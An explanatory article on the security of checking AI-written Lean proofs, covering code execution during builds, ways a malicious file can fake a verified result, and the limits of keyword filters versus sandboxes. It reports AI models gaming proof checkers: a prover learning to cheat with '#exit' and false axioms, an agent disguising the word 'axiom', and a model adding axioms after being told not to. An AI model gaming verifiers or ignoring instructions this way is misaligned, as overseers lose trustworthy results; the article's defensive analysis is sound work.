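# Running AI-Generated Lean Proofs Safely: Code Execution and Isolation

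## How Lean turns a source file into a checked proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks, step by step, proofs of theorems stated in a formal language. It is also a general-purpose programming language. The current version, Lean 4, came out in 2021 and is mostly written in Lean. Mathematicians mainly use it with Mathlib, a community library of more than 9,000 files of definitions and theorems. Engineers use it to prove that software and hardware meet their specifications.

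AI systems now write Lean too, sometimes more than any person could read. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, as a Lean library of 17 million lines. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after running Lean and several other checkers on it. But a Lean file can contain programs as well as mathematics, and some of those programs run while Lean processes the file. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, building a project, opening a file or updating dependencies can execute arbitrary code.

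### One theorem, stage by stage

A very small theorem is enough to show where that code comes in. De Moura and Ullrich, in *The Lean 4 Theorem Prover and Programming Language*, define a function `or` on the two Boolean values, true and false. If its first argument is true, the result is true; otherwise the result is the second argument. They then prove this:

```lean
theorem or_true (b : Bool) : or true b = true := rfl
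```

The part before `:=` is the statement that for every Boolean `b`, `or true b` equals `true`, and the part after it is the proof. `rfl` is short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself.

A file like this normally belongs to a package, and most people compile packages with Lake, Lean's build tool. According to the *Lake* chapter of the Lean Language Reference, Lake processes the package's configuration file, fetches the dependencies (other packages whose code this one uses) at the versions listed in a manifest, and runs Lean on each file whose inputs have changed. A package author can write the configuration in TOML, a plain settings format, or in Lean. A Lean configuration is a program that can use the whole language, and Lake has to run it before compiling any theorems.

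The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter says that Lean then reads the import lines at the top of the file, loads the compiled form of every imported module, and runs any initialisation code those modules contain. Code from the imported libraries may therefore have run before Lean reaches the first theorem.

Lean next parses the characters into a syntax tree. It processes the file one command at a time, and any command can add new notation for later commands. The parser therefore consists of the Lean developers' code plus any grammar added by imports and earlier lines. The built-in grammar is enough for `or_true`.

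The tree goes on to elaboration, the stage at which Lean turns source text into formal terms. The target language is Lean's core type theory, which is much sparser than what people type and leaves nothing implicit. In `or_true`, for example, `rfl` has two hidden parameters, a type and an element of that type. The elaborator works out that they must be `Bool` and `or true b`. Written out, the result is roughly this:

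```lean
fun (b : Bool) => @rfl Bool (or true b)
```

This is the proof term, the complete formal object that represents the proof.

Few interesting theorems have proof terms that a person would want to write by hand. Even the similar-looking claim that `or b b` equals `b` takes more work, because Lean cannot evaluate `or b b` without knowing the value of `b`, so the proof has to treat true and false separately. For larger proofs, authors usually call tactics, which are procedures that construct proof terms. The tactic `simp`, for instance, simplifies a goal by rewriting it with theorems that library authors have marked for that purpose. Tactics are Lean programs, and any user can write one and use it on the next line of the same file.

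A tactic is a metaprogram, meaning Lean code that runs during elaboration. So are macros, which rewrite syntax into other syntax, and custom commands. Legitimate projects depend on metaprograms. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than fifty people settled some 22 million possible implications between algebraic laws. They wrote their own `equation` command, which generates two formal versions of a law from one description, along with theorems relating the two.

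Elaboration is the stage where a file's author can run their own code. Elaborators have access to `IO`, which Lean programs use to interact with the outside world. According to the manual, they rarely use it, and the exceptions it gives are calls to external tools and solvers. This is how people normally write metaprograms, but Lean does not enforce it.

The finished term then goes to the kernel, the small program that checks proof terms against Lean's logical rules. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a term of that type, so checking a proof means checking the term's type. Here the term proves that `or true b` equals `or true b`, while the theorem states that `or true b` equals `true`, so the kernel has to confirm that the two statements match. It unfolds the definition of `or`, takes the branch for a first argument of true, arrives at `true`, and accepts the theorem. Lean's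 developers wrote all of the checking code, in C++. However, the kernel runs in the same operating-system process as the metaprograms, and often at the same time. *A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline* (Ullrich, 2026) lists proof elaboration and kernel checking among the tasks that Lean now runs in parallel.

After the last command, Lean stores the module's declarations and proofs in a binary .olean file. The file keeps the data as it was laid out in memory, so a later Lean process can map it back directly. When another file imports the module, Lean reads `or_true` from the .olean file without checking the proof again, and usually without loading the proof term. Finally, the compiler translates functions such as `or` into C. It generates no code for `or_true`, because proofs aren't needed at run time.

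### What a proof is allowed to assume

When the kernel accepts a theorem, the theorem follows from the axioms in force. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and any author can declare one. The *Axioms* chapter of the Lean manual has a two-line example that declares a contradiction as an axiom and derives 2 = 5 from it. The kernel accepts this proof because the derivation is valid.

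Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when someone forms a new type by identifying related elements, those elements become equal in the new type.
- `Classical.choice`: from the bare fact that a type has at least one element, one can obtain an element.

The theorem `or_true` needs none of them. The law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false, does.

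Authors also leave gaps in proofs by using the keyword `sorry`, which Lean translates into an axiom, `sorryAx`, that proves anything. Lean warns about a `sorry` in the theorem at hand, but a gap in an earlier theorem is easier to miss. The editor puts a blue double check mark next to a theorem once the kernel has accepted it, even if the proof relies on an earlier theorem that uses `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` exposes such gaps by listing every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. An axiom check compares that list with the permitted axioms. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran this check on the five main theorems of Alpöge's library, which has 175,187 modules including its dependencies, and found only the three standard axioms.

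Native evaluation also shows up in this list. Some statements are calculations, such as the claim that the numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500. The tactic `decide` proves such a statement by evaluating it with the rules of the logic, which can be very slow. The tactic `native_decide` compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it, and takes the answer as proved, and the kernel does not repeat the calculation.

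This faster method gives less certainty because it enlarges the trusted code base, which is all the software that must be correct for the verdict to be reliable. The trusted code base now includes the Lean compiler, its runtime system, the code generator behind them, and any fast code that a library author has substituted for a slower Lean definition. If a substitute ever gives a different answer from the definition it replaces, someone can use the difference to prove a false statement. Bolan and colleagues did not allow `native_decide` in their project.

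Through Lean 4.28, all such proofs listed the same general axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Lean 4.29, released on March 27, 2026, introduced a separate axiom for each computation, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0* (2026) release notes. Each axiom has `_native` in its name and asserts only the result of its computation. Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, told users that they could click on an axiom's name to jump to the tactic that added it. Audits are more precise because a reader can see exactly which results depend on trusting the compiler, but those results are no more thoroughly checked than before. An older script that searches the listing for `Lean.trustCompiler` will find nothing in newer proofs, whereas a script that permits only the three standard axioms still works.

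### Why a small kernel is enough for proofs written in good faith

Many people wrote Lean's large body of automation, and it certainly contains bugs, but these bugs do not let false theorems through. If `simp` has an error, either it fails to produce a term and the author sees a message, or it produces a wrong term and the kernel rejects it. A reader therefore doesn't need to trust the tactics, only the kernel, the logic it implements and the computer it runs on.

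Anyone can also export the terms to a file and give them to an external checker, a separate program that applies the same logical rules. A bug in one checker then does damage only if the others share it. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that this arrangement worked well for many years, with very few soundness bugs, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. An honest author could run into such a bug only by accident.

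The kernel can reject only what reaches it, and users can rely on its answer only if it gets back to them unaltered. According to *Trust*, an online guide, nobody needs to trust the tactics for exported proofs, but for proofs that stay inside Lean, users also rely on the elaborator, the parser and the rest of the program. Bolan and colleagues add that Lean gives users some freedom to put declarations into its environment, the store of accepted results, without a check, so they replayed the stored declarations through a kernel from the beginning. If the author means well, such a replay guards against rare mistakes, but an author who wants a false theorem accepted has every reason to look for a way to skip the check.

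The *Validating a Lean Proof* chapter of the Lean Language Reference distinguishes between honest and malicious proof attempts in its advice. An honest attempt aims to produce a valid proof. It may contain mistakes, including bugs in tactics and other metaprograms, but not code whose only evident purpose is to get around the system, such as a debugging option that switches off the kernel's check. Malicious code goes out of its way to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. Lean's developers put unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs in this class.

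The classification makes more sense as a rule for the recipient than as a judgment of the model's intent, since a language model that writes a clumsy but correct proof has not tried to trick anyone. The case for the small kernel depends on the author's good faith, and someone who has not read an AI-written file has no grounds for assuming it. Reviewing the file would change the classification, but that is impractical for a proof of 17 million lines.

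### Three questions about an untrusted file

Someone who receives such a file faces three risks. Each calls for different safeguards, and one that works well against one risk may do nothing about the others.

A Lean file can harm the computer that compiles it even if its proof is correct. For example, a file could prove `or_true` and, during elaboration, copy the user's private documents to a stranger. The kernel would still correctly accept the theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities accepted the Riemann proof on four criteria: the statement is correct, the library compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. None of these covers the safety of the computers involved. Dozens of people reported compiling the library within about a day, and each build would have run any metaprogram the library contained.

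A file may leave the computer unharmed but make Lean report success for a theorem that has no valid proof. Metaprograms run in the same process as the kernel, and that process also produces the check marks and the axiom listing. When Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug in July 2026, they noted in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) release notes that a malicious metaprogram in that position already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. An attacker who controls the computer can also make it display any verdict. For both reasons, Comparator, the developers' tool for suspect proofs, builds the file in a sandbox and checks the exported proof outside it.

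Lean can accept a proof of a statement that doesn't mean what the reader thinks it means. Suppose the file had defined `or` as a function that always returns true. The text of `or_true` would be the same, the proof would still be `rfl`, and every checker would accept it, but the theorem would no longer be about "or". This can also happen by accident. In Lean, 0 − 1 equals 0 for natural numbers, and 1/0 equals 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can easily mean something its author did not intend. Bolan and colleagues see human review as the only check on such mistakes. Review was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement was a short definition in Mathlib that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement.

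## What a Lean file can do to the machine that builds it

A Lean file can run any command that the person building it could run. Lean's developers warn that building, opening or updating a project can run code from its dependencies as well as its own. They recommend handling code that may be malicious in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system).

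The problem is older than AI-written proofs. In *algorithm for avoiding having my hard drive wiped*, Buzzard (2022) asked other Lean users how to open twenty student projects safely. Mario Carneiro replied that it was "completely unsafe to run lean code" and that anyone who needed protection should use an external sandbox, which limits what a process can reach. They were discussing Lean 3, the previous version, but the answer is the same for Lean 4.

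### A file that starts another program

This file is harmless, and it shows the whole mechanism:

```lean
def showAccount : IO Unit := do
  let name ← IO.Process.run { cmd := "whoami", args := #[] }
  IO.println name

#eval showAccount

theorem small_sum : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The first three lines define a program called `showAccount`. It calls `IO.Process.run`, which, according to Lean's *Processes* chapter, starts another program, waits for it to finish and returns its output as text. Here the other program is `whoami`, a standard utility, separate from Lean, that prints the name of the current user account. `IO.println` then prints the returned text.

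The definition alone does not run `whoami`. Lean's *Summary* explains that a value of type `IO` only describes a program with side effects (effects beyond the calculation itself, such as reading a file). Lean's run-time system carries out the description as a separate step. Here the `#eval` command triggers that step, so `whoami` runs while Lean is still processing the file.

Opening the file in an editor with Lean support shows the user's account name beside the `#eval` line, and building it with Lake puts the name in the build log. Lake saves the log and prints it again on later builds if the inputs have not changed, so the message can reappear without the program running again. A program that prints nothing can also run without leaving a message in the log.

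A Lean file could run any other program on the machine in place of `whoami`. Running programs this way is an ordinary, documented feature of the language. Gupta's *Spawning a Child Process*, part of a community cookbook for Lean programmers, gives essentially the same recipe and lists fetching a web page as one use.

### Code inside the source files

An evaluation command such as `#eval` runs as soon as Lean reaches it. This is the easiest form of code execution to spot, because the command and its effect are in the same place.

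Custom tactics and commands are harder to spot. Defining one has no outside effect because its code runs only when someone uses it. An author can define a tactic in one file and call it from a proof in another, where it looks like any other proof step. A macro can also expand into an evaluation command that doesn't appear in the file that uses the macro.

In *PSA about trusting Lean proofs*, a discussion opened by Limperg (2023), Carneiro pointed out that Lean 4 makes it easy to override what `def` or `#print axioms` means. A reader therefore can't assume that familiar keywords will run the usual code.

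Initialisation code runs earlier than either. An `initialize` block prepares a module for use, typically by setting up tables that its tactics need, and it can perform any `IO` action. According to Lean's documentation, these blocks run in files that import the module, not in the file that defines them. Robin Arnez, replying to Phan (2025) in *When do `initialize` blocks run?*, added that they also run when someone starts a compiled program that depends on the module.

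Importing the module is enough to run its initialisation code, even if the importing file never uses anything from it. Downloading a library in compiled form does not avoid the risk, because Lean loads the .olean files and then runs the initialisation code stored in them. A program that imports .olean files does not run this code by default. According to Lean's documentation, the Lean frontend, which processes source files, turns on its execution at startup. A separate checking tool can read the same files without running the code.

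### Code in the project around them

Lake elaborates a configuration written in Lean when it first sets up a package and again whenever the file changes. Otherwise, it uses a stored copy. The configuration can use `run_io` to perform an `IO` action during elaboration. According to the Lean Language Reference, the upload command `lake cache put-staged` does not execute arbitrary user code because it does not load the project's configuration. The safe assumption is that commands that do load it can run code.

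The configuration can also contain custom build steps, scripts and hooks. A post-update hook runs after `lake update` successfully fetches newer versions of a project's dependencies, whether the command is run in the package that declares the hook or in a project that depends on that package. In the manual's example, Mathlib's hook overwrites the main project's `lean-toolchain` file, which selects the version of Lean, with Mathlib's own version. It then builds and runs a program that fetches precompiled files. This is convenient for Mathlib's users, but a hostile package could use the same kind of hook to rewrite other files or run other programs.

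Choosing the plain TOML format closes this route for the project's own configuration, but has no effect on dependencies that use the Lean format or on the source files.

Every dependency, direct or indirect, can use all of these routes. An attack through a dependency is called a supply-chain attack. Lake limits the exposure by recording exact versions in the manifest, but `lake update` without a package name upgrades everything. If a project's Lean configuration names a Git repository without a revision, Lake takes the current state of the `master` branch. Someone who gained control of one small package could then reach every project that updated it.

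Fixed versions protect the source code better than they protect the compiled files. Package authors can offer prebuilt files through a cache or a GitHub release, and Lake can download these instead of compiling the source. According to the manual, Lake does not yet use cryptographically secure hashes for such files. Its hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file's contents, can catch accidental damage but may not catch deliberate forgery. Someone could therefore review every line of a dependency's source and still run compiled code that doesn't match it. The `--no-cache` option avoids this mismatch by making Lake compile all packages locally, but compiling runs any metaprograms in the source.

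Native code is the last route. The attribute `extern` connects a Lean declaration to a function written in C or another language. As the Lean Language Reference's *Foreign Function Interface* chapter explains, Lean can call such a function during elaboration only after someone has compiled the module into a shared library and loaded it, so a file cannot run an `extern` function that it declares itself. Projects can legitimately load such libraries to make tactics run faster. The setting `precompileModules` makes Lake compile a package's modules to native code, which Lean loads whenever a file imports them. Lean also provides functions that let a running program load a library or plugin, and loading a plugin runs its initialisation code.

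Removing Lean's `IO` functions would not be enough to make it safe, because native code can have side effects without them. Henrik Böving raised this problem in *lockdown mode* (2025), a discussion of a proposal to switch off side effects by default. An attacker could link C code into a compiled tactic, and that code could open a network connection directly through the operating system, bypassing any limits Lean placed on its own functions.

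Which of these routes an AI system can use depends on what it submits. A coding agent that manages a whole project controls the configuration and the dependencies, while a model that sends one file to be compiled against a fixed copy of Mathlib has no direct control over either.

### Editors and long-running servers

Opening a file in an editor with Lean support runs the same code as a build, possibly more often. Such editors typically start Lean through Lake, which loads the project's configuration. Lean then processes the file to display errors and the state of each proof. Functional Programming in Lean's *Additional Conveniences* section warns that Lean executes an `IO` action in `#eval` again whenever it needs to refresh this information, which can happen at unpredictable times. An action that writes to a file may therefore write repeatedly while the user only scrolls and types. Someone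 who wants to read a suspicious file before running it needs a text viewer without Lean support.

AI systems often use Lean through a REPL (read-eval-print loop), a program that stays open, accepts pieces of code and returns Lean's messages. Keeping it open saves time because Lean doesn't have to reload Mathlib for every attempt. Voss (2025), in *Can Lean REPL/LeanInteract be sandboxed?*, described a service that passed users' ordinary text to a language model and then ran the Lean code the model wrote. Voss correctly suspected that this allowed arbitrary code execution. A user doesn't need to know any Lean to attack such a service, since they can try to prompt the model to write harmful code. Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean's developers, replied by pointing to the sandbox that Mathlib uses for its automated builds.

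In a REPL, initialisation code runs when the server loads the imports, and evaluation commands and tactics run as each submission arrives. If the same process handles many submissions, code in one can interfere with how the next is checked. A time limit may not stop everything a submission starts, because Lean can launch another program and continue without waiting for it. On Windows, that program ends when Lean does. Lean's documentation doesn't guarantee this on Linux or macOS, so a server that stops only the Lean process at the time limit may leave the other program running.

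### What the code can reach

In the example, `whoami` prints the name of whoever started Lean, because a program that Lean starts normally runs under the same account. The Lean Language Reference makes this explicit in its description of an option that turns off Lake's sandbox: the untrusted code then has all the permissions of the user who ran the command. On an ordinary computer, this exposes three things:

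- **Files.** The code can read, change or delete anything the user can, inside or outside the project. Lean cannot simply give up file access. When Böving (2022), in *lake seccomp*, suggested that Lake should block dangerous requests to the operating system before running user code, another user, Mac, objected that Lean has to read, write and map files in order to compile anything. That is enough power to wipe whatever the user has access to.
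- **Credentials.** A home directory often contains login keys and saved access tokens. Programs started from Lean also inherit its environment variables, the named settings that a process receives when it starts, and many servers keep passwords and tokens there.
- **Network.** The code can send out what it has found, download more programs, or contact other machines that trust this one.

Adam Topaz, replying to Buzzard, worried more about a command that silently copied a folder of keys than about one that erased the disk. The owner would notice an erased disk but may go on using a stolen key for months. A server that checks AI-written proofs may well store the key it uses for paid access to the language model, and perhaps the results of every earlier run.

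### Why the kernel does not prevent any of this

The kernel did check that the term after `:=` in the definition of `showAccount` has the type `IO Unit`, the type of programs that return no useful value. A program that deleted a folder could have the same type and would pass the same check. The kernel's rules determine which terms have which types, but they do not cover what happens to the computer when the run-time system runs the program a term describes.

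The kernel also correctly accepts `small_sum`, and an axiom check finds no axioms, but neither result shows whether the file was safe to build.

Tactics run to produce a proof term, so their side effects happen before the kernel has anything to check. Those effects remain even if the kernel rejects the term or the tactic never produces one. Automated proof search typically discards many failed attempts for each success, and a system that keeps one of a thousand candidate proofs may have run code from all of them.

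### From a side effect to a false verdict

Access to the machine also gives an author ways to get a bad proof accepted, one of which works entirely within the running process. Limperg showed that a metaprogram could put an unchecked "proof" of a false statement directly into Lean's store of accepted results. Kevin Buzzard then ran `#print axioms` on a theorem that used it, and Lean reported that the theorem depended on no axioms. A replay in a new process catches this because the kernel then checks the bogus proof and rejects it.

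Changes on disk are more persistent, since the new process may read the changed files. An attacker has three obvious targets.

An untrusted solution could tamper with the trusted statement of the theorem. Suppose an operator stores the challenge, the file that states the theorem to be proved, in the same folder as the solution. While Lean builds the solution, a metaprogram could rewrite the challenge so that it states an easier theorem, or alter a definition that the challenge imports. A later comparison would show that the two statements match, even though the solution doesn't prove the original theorem. The operator needs a copy of the challenge where the build cannot write.

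An attacker could also tamper with the library. Since Lean does not recheck imported proofs, they could replace one of Mathlib's .olean files with a version containing a false lemma. Every later proof that used the lemma would inherit the error, including honest proofs by other people. An ordinary rebuild might not reveal the change, because Lake saves time by keeping each compiled file's hash in a separate file and normally reads that instead of recalculating the hash. The option `--rehash` makes Lake recalculate the hashes, but an attacker who can overwrite the library can probably overwrite Lake's records too. It is safer to discard the compiled files and start from a clean copy. This is also why Comparator has a rule against building the solution in its folder beforehand.

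The most damaging target is Lean itself. Its usual installer puts the compiler and kernel in the user's home directory, where code with the user's permissions can replace them. Joachim Breitner, another Lean developer, argued in the discussion Limperg began that if arbitrary code can do arbitrary `IO`, including replacing the kernel with a tampered one, protection against malicious proofs inside that system seems impossible. An attacker could instead edit the `lean-toolchain` file so that the next build uses an older release with a known soundness bug, which lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement.

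The Lean Language Reference says that once a malicious library has compromised a computer, "no further meaningful checks are possible". This applies to the axiom check, the replay and any external checker installed on the same machine, because the attacker may have changed them or the files they read. Deleting the suspicious project does not repair the machine. In the discussion that Böving started, Gabriel Ebner recommended making a project's `.git` folder read-only during a build. That folder can contain scripts that Git runs later, outside the sandbox.

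### Is Lean any worse than LaTeX or Rust?

Lean's developers point out that essentially every programming language ecosystem has this danger, including LaTeX, the typesetting system most mathematicians use to write their papers. The comparison is fair, but LaTeX has stricter defaults. A LaTeX document can start other programs through a feature called shell escape. Unless the user turns on the full feature, TeX Live, a widely used distribution, allows only a short list of approved programs, while Lean has no such list.

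The programming language Rust is a closer match, since opening an unknown Rust project is about as risky as opening an unknown Lean project. rust-analyzer, which provides Rust support in many editors, assumes all code is trusted, according to its *Security* page. By default it runs a project's build scripts and procedural macros, which are programs that generate Rust code during compilation. Configuration files in the project can also replace the Rust compiler with another program.

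Arthur Paulino made the same comparison in *lockdown mode*, but wrote that although Rust's build scripts can also do arbitrary damage, the risk there is more contained, whereas in Lean it is spread across the code base. The rust-analyzer list weakens his point a little, because it includes several places besides build scripts and is explicitly incomplete. Still, a Rust build script has its own file, and procedural macros belong in packages declared as procedural-macro packages, so a reviewer can find most of the code that runs at compile time before opening the project in an editor. In Lean, any source file can define a tactic on one line and run it on the next, so such code could appear anywhere in the 17 million lines of Alpöge's library.

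Someone who receives a Lean proof only wants to know whether it is correct, and runs the author's code only because Lean has to elaborate the source before there is a proof term to check. By contrast, someone who adds a Rust library to a program intends to run it, so a hostile author would usually get a chance to attack even if compilation were perfectly safe.

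## Screening the source before it runs

A Lean file can do harm only if someone runs it, so an obvious defence is to inspect the text first and reject anything that looks dangerous. The simplest tool is a keyword filter, which searches the text for listed words, such as `#eval`, `axiom` or `sorry`, and rejects any file that contains one.

A filter takes a few lines of code in any programming language, runs in milliseconds, and works on every operating system without needing Lean. It also checks the file before any of its code runs, whereas the kernel and the axiom check come too late to protect the machine.

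Many bad AI-written proofs are crude enough to be caught by screening the source. Patel (2025), in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally introduced axioms after being told not to. A filter can also block proofs that rely on a known bug. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains that before Lean 4.20.0, the search tactic `apply?` could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked, and without the usual `sorry` warning. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had this flaw. A finished proof doesn't need `apply?`, so banning the word would have caught them, but only someone who knew about the bug would have thought to ban it.

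Filtering is most useful when the model controls very little of the file. In the system described in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), the surrounding program supplies the imports, the options and the theorem statement, and the model writes only the tactic body, the part after `by`. The model's instructions forbid seven words, including `axiom`, `unsafe` and `sorry`, as well as any new declaration, import, option or command. Most routes to code execution need one of these or a project configuration, which the model doesn't control either.

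A model can ignore instructions in its prompt, so the surrounding program has to enforce them. The program also has to keep the pasted text inside the proof. *Code with Proofs* (GasStationManager, 2024) announced a website where people post programming problems and others submit code with proofs of correctness. The site first compiled each submitted function separately, because a submission could otherwise turn the theorem after it into a comment. Within thirteen hours of the announcement, Kevin Buzzard and Eric Wieser were getting bogus solutions accepted by other means. The judge in SAIR Foundation's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, a competition for AI-written Lean proofs, avoids pasting by writing the goal in one file and keeping the submission in another, which must define a term of the required type.

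### Twenty student projects

The best-known attempt to screen Lean files by hand was Buzzard's in February 2022. Before marking his twenty student projects, he searched them for `run_cmd`, a command that runs a metaprogram, and asked other users whether that was enough. The projects used Lean 3, whose commands and modules had different names from today's.

He had also meant to search for imports of `system.io`, the module that gave Lean 3 programs access to files and other programs. But he found that one of Mathlib's core tactic files imported it, so the search was useless because a project that used Mathlib could reach the module without mentioning it.

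Jason Rute, another user, thought a search might be enough if the students were "just ordinary villains", and suggested more function names to look for. He added that a student could write a custom tactic instead of using `run_cmd`, and could shorten the function names by opening their namespace (the group of names they belong to).

Just over an hour later, Mario Carneiro posted a short file that started another program on the reader's machine. It did not import `system.io`, use `run_cmd` or `#eval`, or refer to anything with "io" in its name. It disguised the text that a search would have caught and decoded that text only while Lean was processing the file.

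Carneiro had already recommended an external sandbox. Others suggested a container, a remote machine or an old laptop with no internet connection, and one user asked for something like the safe mode of Agda, another proof assistant. Buzzard, however, wanted to get on with his marking. Böving wrote that evening that setting up a sandbox was probably a bit much to ask of mathematicians, even with exact instructions. Much of the appeal of a text search is that anyone can do it right away, without setting anything up.

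Searching the imports is even less useful in Lean 4, where `IO` is available by default. The file that ran `whoami` in the previous section has no imports.

### Why searching for words fails

Keyword filters are unreliable for Lean because a file can add to the language while Lean is reading it. A word can change meaning partway through the file, and dangerous operations need not have recognisable names.

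*AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a cloud service for checking Lean proofs, gives an example in which a file defines a new command with a reassuring name that expands into an axiom asserting a contradiction. A custom tactic, also with a harmless name, then uses that axiom to prove that 1 equals 2. The final theorem contains no suspicious words.

A search for `axiom` would still catch this file, because the word appears in the definition of the new command. The same search would have missed a file that an AI coding agent submitted to FormalQualBench, Math Inc.'s benchmark for writing Lean proofs. Xin and colleagues report that the file joined two fragments to make the word, then had Lean process the result as a command. Carneiro had already used a similar disguise as a demonstration.

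The operator could add macros, custom tactics and text-joining functions to the list, but that would not solve the underlying problem. A macro is a program, and in general the only way to find out what it produces is to run it. Running the file's code to screen it would expose the machine to that code.

A Lean file can be misleading even when nothing in it is disguised. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) used one ordinary line to make the plus sign mean multiplication for natural numbers, then proved that 1 + 0 = 0. The file passed a normal build, the axiom check and a replay, and Lean still displayed the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. The proof was valid because the theorem actually meant 1 × 0 = 0.

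Filters also reject harmless text. A naive search for `constant`, one of the seven words forbidden in *Lean Graph Search*, would match `constantCoeff`, Mathlib's name for the function that returns the constant term of a power series. A search for `sorry` would match the word even in a comment. SAIR Foundation maintains 24 tests to check that its judge distinguishes banned words from longer words that contain them.

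### Allowing only what is known

A stronger screen lists what a file may contain and rejects everything else. This allowlist works better on parsed commands than on raw text, because a parser can distinguish code from comments and a command from part of a name.

An allowlist also works when a file can change Lean's grammar. A command can change the syntax only for the commands after it, so a checker can parse each command and confirm that it is on the list before moving to the next. If the list excludes everything that adds syntax or runs code, the file cannot change the grammar. The checker has to approve imports before loading them, since loading a module can run its initialisation code. It also has to check inside each proof, because the tactic `run_tac` can run a metaprogram there.

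*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat team, 2026) provides the best evidence for screening parsed source. The team was training a model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for proofs that passed an automatic check. The file had to compile and contain the original theorem, but the model could change everything around the theorem. Around the 80th training step, the success rate rose sharply because the model had learned to cheat.

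The team found nine patterns of cheating. In one, the model wrote `#exit` above the theorem, which makes Lean stop reading, so the required statement was in the file but Lean never processed it. Other files declared a false axiom, added a contradictory assumption or redefined a concept used in the problem. The team then wrote a small parser that turns each file into a syntax tree (a structured representation of its code), compared the tree with that of the original problem, and resumed training from step 80 with the new check. It tested the cheating model and the retrained model on the same 1,024 problems:

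| Proofs that pass | Cheating model | Retrained model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compilation | 1,003 | 715 |
| Compilation and a check of the theorem's statement | 999 | 702 |
| Both of these and the syntax-tree check | 286 | 499 |

By the old standard, the cheating model had solved 97.6% of the problems. The syntax-tree check reduced that to 27.9%, and the retrained model reached 48.7%. Screening therefore removed many bad proofs and led to a better prover. It is harder to judge the screen's own errors from these figures, because they do not separate cheating from honest proofs that happened to use a forbidden construct. The team also uses its own parser rather than Lean's, so a file that the two parse differently could get past the screen.

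Strict rules exclude a lot of legitimate Lean. A ban on new syntax would reject the `equation` command that Bolan and colleagues wrote for their project, along with the local notation mathematicians use to keep formulas readable. A model that can supply only a tactic body cannot state a helper lemma separately and use it in several theorems. The public AXLE service restricts imports to a fixed set, typically just Mathlib, and someone has to build and register any larger project in advance. That is reasonable for competition problems but would not work for a library as large as Alpöge's.

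Patel's results give an idea of how many proofs one such rule would reject. Claude Opus 4.5 produced 234 proofs that compiled without `sorry`, of which 203 passed *SafeVerify*, a tool that compares a compiled solution with a compiled challenge. Across the models tested, most failures came from `native_decide`, which a keyword filter could ban just as easily. One proof used it to count the solutions of a competition problem by brute force, which defeats the purpose of the problem. But many uses were harmless, such as calculating that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2. Patel noted that a prompt could easily have told the models to avoid the tactic, so many of these rejections are avoidable if the prompt states the rules.

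### What current tools ban

Some features are easier to find in the source than in the compiled file. The *SafeVerify* documentation names `implemented_by`, `extern` and `noncomputable`, and suggests banning them with a source scan if they matter for the task. It cites the judging script of GasStationManager's website as an example.

The attribute `implemented_by` makes the compiler substitute another function for the one the author defined. In the discussion of the website, Wieser defined a number, proved that it was at least two, and attached a substitute that made Lean print 0 when evaluating the number. The proof was correct, but it applied to the definition, not the code that ran. This matters a great deal on a site that accepts programs with proofs of correctness, but much less for a purely mathematical theorem, unless the proof uses native evaluation. Carneiro explained that the substitution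 is hard to detect later because the compiled code contains only the replacement and no record of the original definition.

GasStationManager therefore planned to scan submissions for the word. Kim Morrison, who worked on Lean's replay tool, replied that "one could easily subvert a text scan". The *SafeVerify* documentation also warns that the tool does not cover code that changes files during compilation, and recommends compiling in a sandbox.

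*LeanParanoia*, a tool by Oliver Dressler, runs more than a dozen checks, including a scan of the source. By default, the scan rejects patterns such as `local instance`, which Rute used to change the plus sign, and `local notation`. The scan is useful because the tool has no trusted challenge file to compare the theorem with. Users can add patterns or exempt ones they need. According to its documentation, the tool is new, cannot guarantee complete soundness, and is no substitute for comparing an important proof with a trusted challenge.

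SAIR Foundation's judge bans nine words. Four leave a gap in a proof, two print debugging messages, and three run code (`run_tac`, `initialize` and `builtin_initialize`). The judge also limits imports to Mathlib and its own modules, and checks what each finished proof depends on. Its 79 public test cases include attempts to get around these rules and legitimate proofs that an earlier version rejected. The list of banned words does not include `#eval`, so another project that used the same list would still need a sandbox.

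Comparator relies on its sandbox instead of a filter. In a discussion started by Rute (*FRO's new verifier*, 2025), Böving explained that Comparator treats the solution as "arbitrarily evil".

### Using a filter alongside other checks

Filters mostly duplicate later checks when the only concern is whether a proof is valid. Hatfield (2026), in *zero-trust AI benchmark*, tested an AI model on 297 unsolved conjectures and combined a list of 19 banned words with compilation and an axiom check. Hatfield names three of the words, `sorry`, `admit` and `native_decide`, and each normally leaves an extra axiom that the axiom check would find anyway. The filter finds them sooner and can point to the line, which helps a model that is about to try again.

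A wrongly rejected proof is then usually only delayed. *Magenta* (2026) is a system that alternates between mathematical reasoning and Lean. Its error-sorting prompt groups forbidden words, altered statements and most rejections by *SafeVerify* with syntax errors. The model can fix these errors without changing the mathematics.

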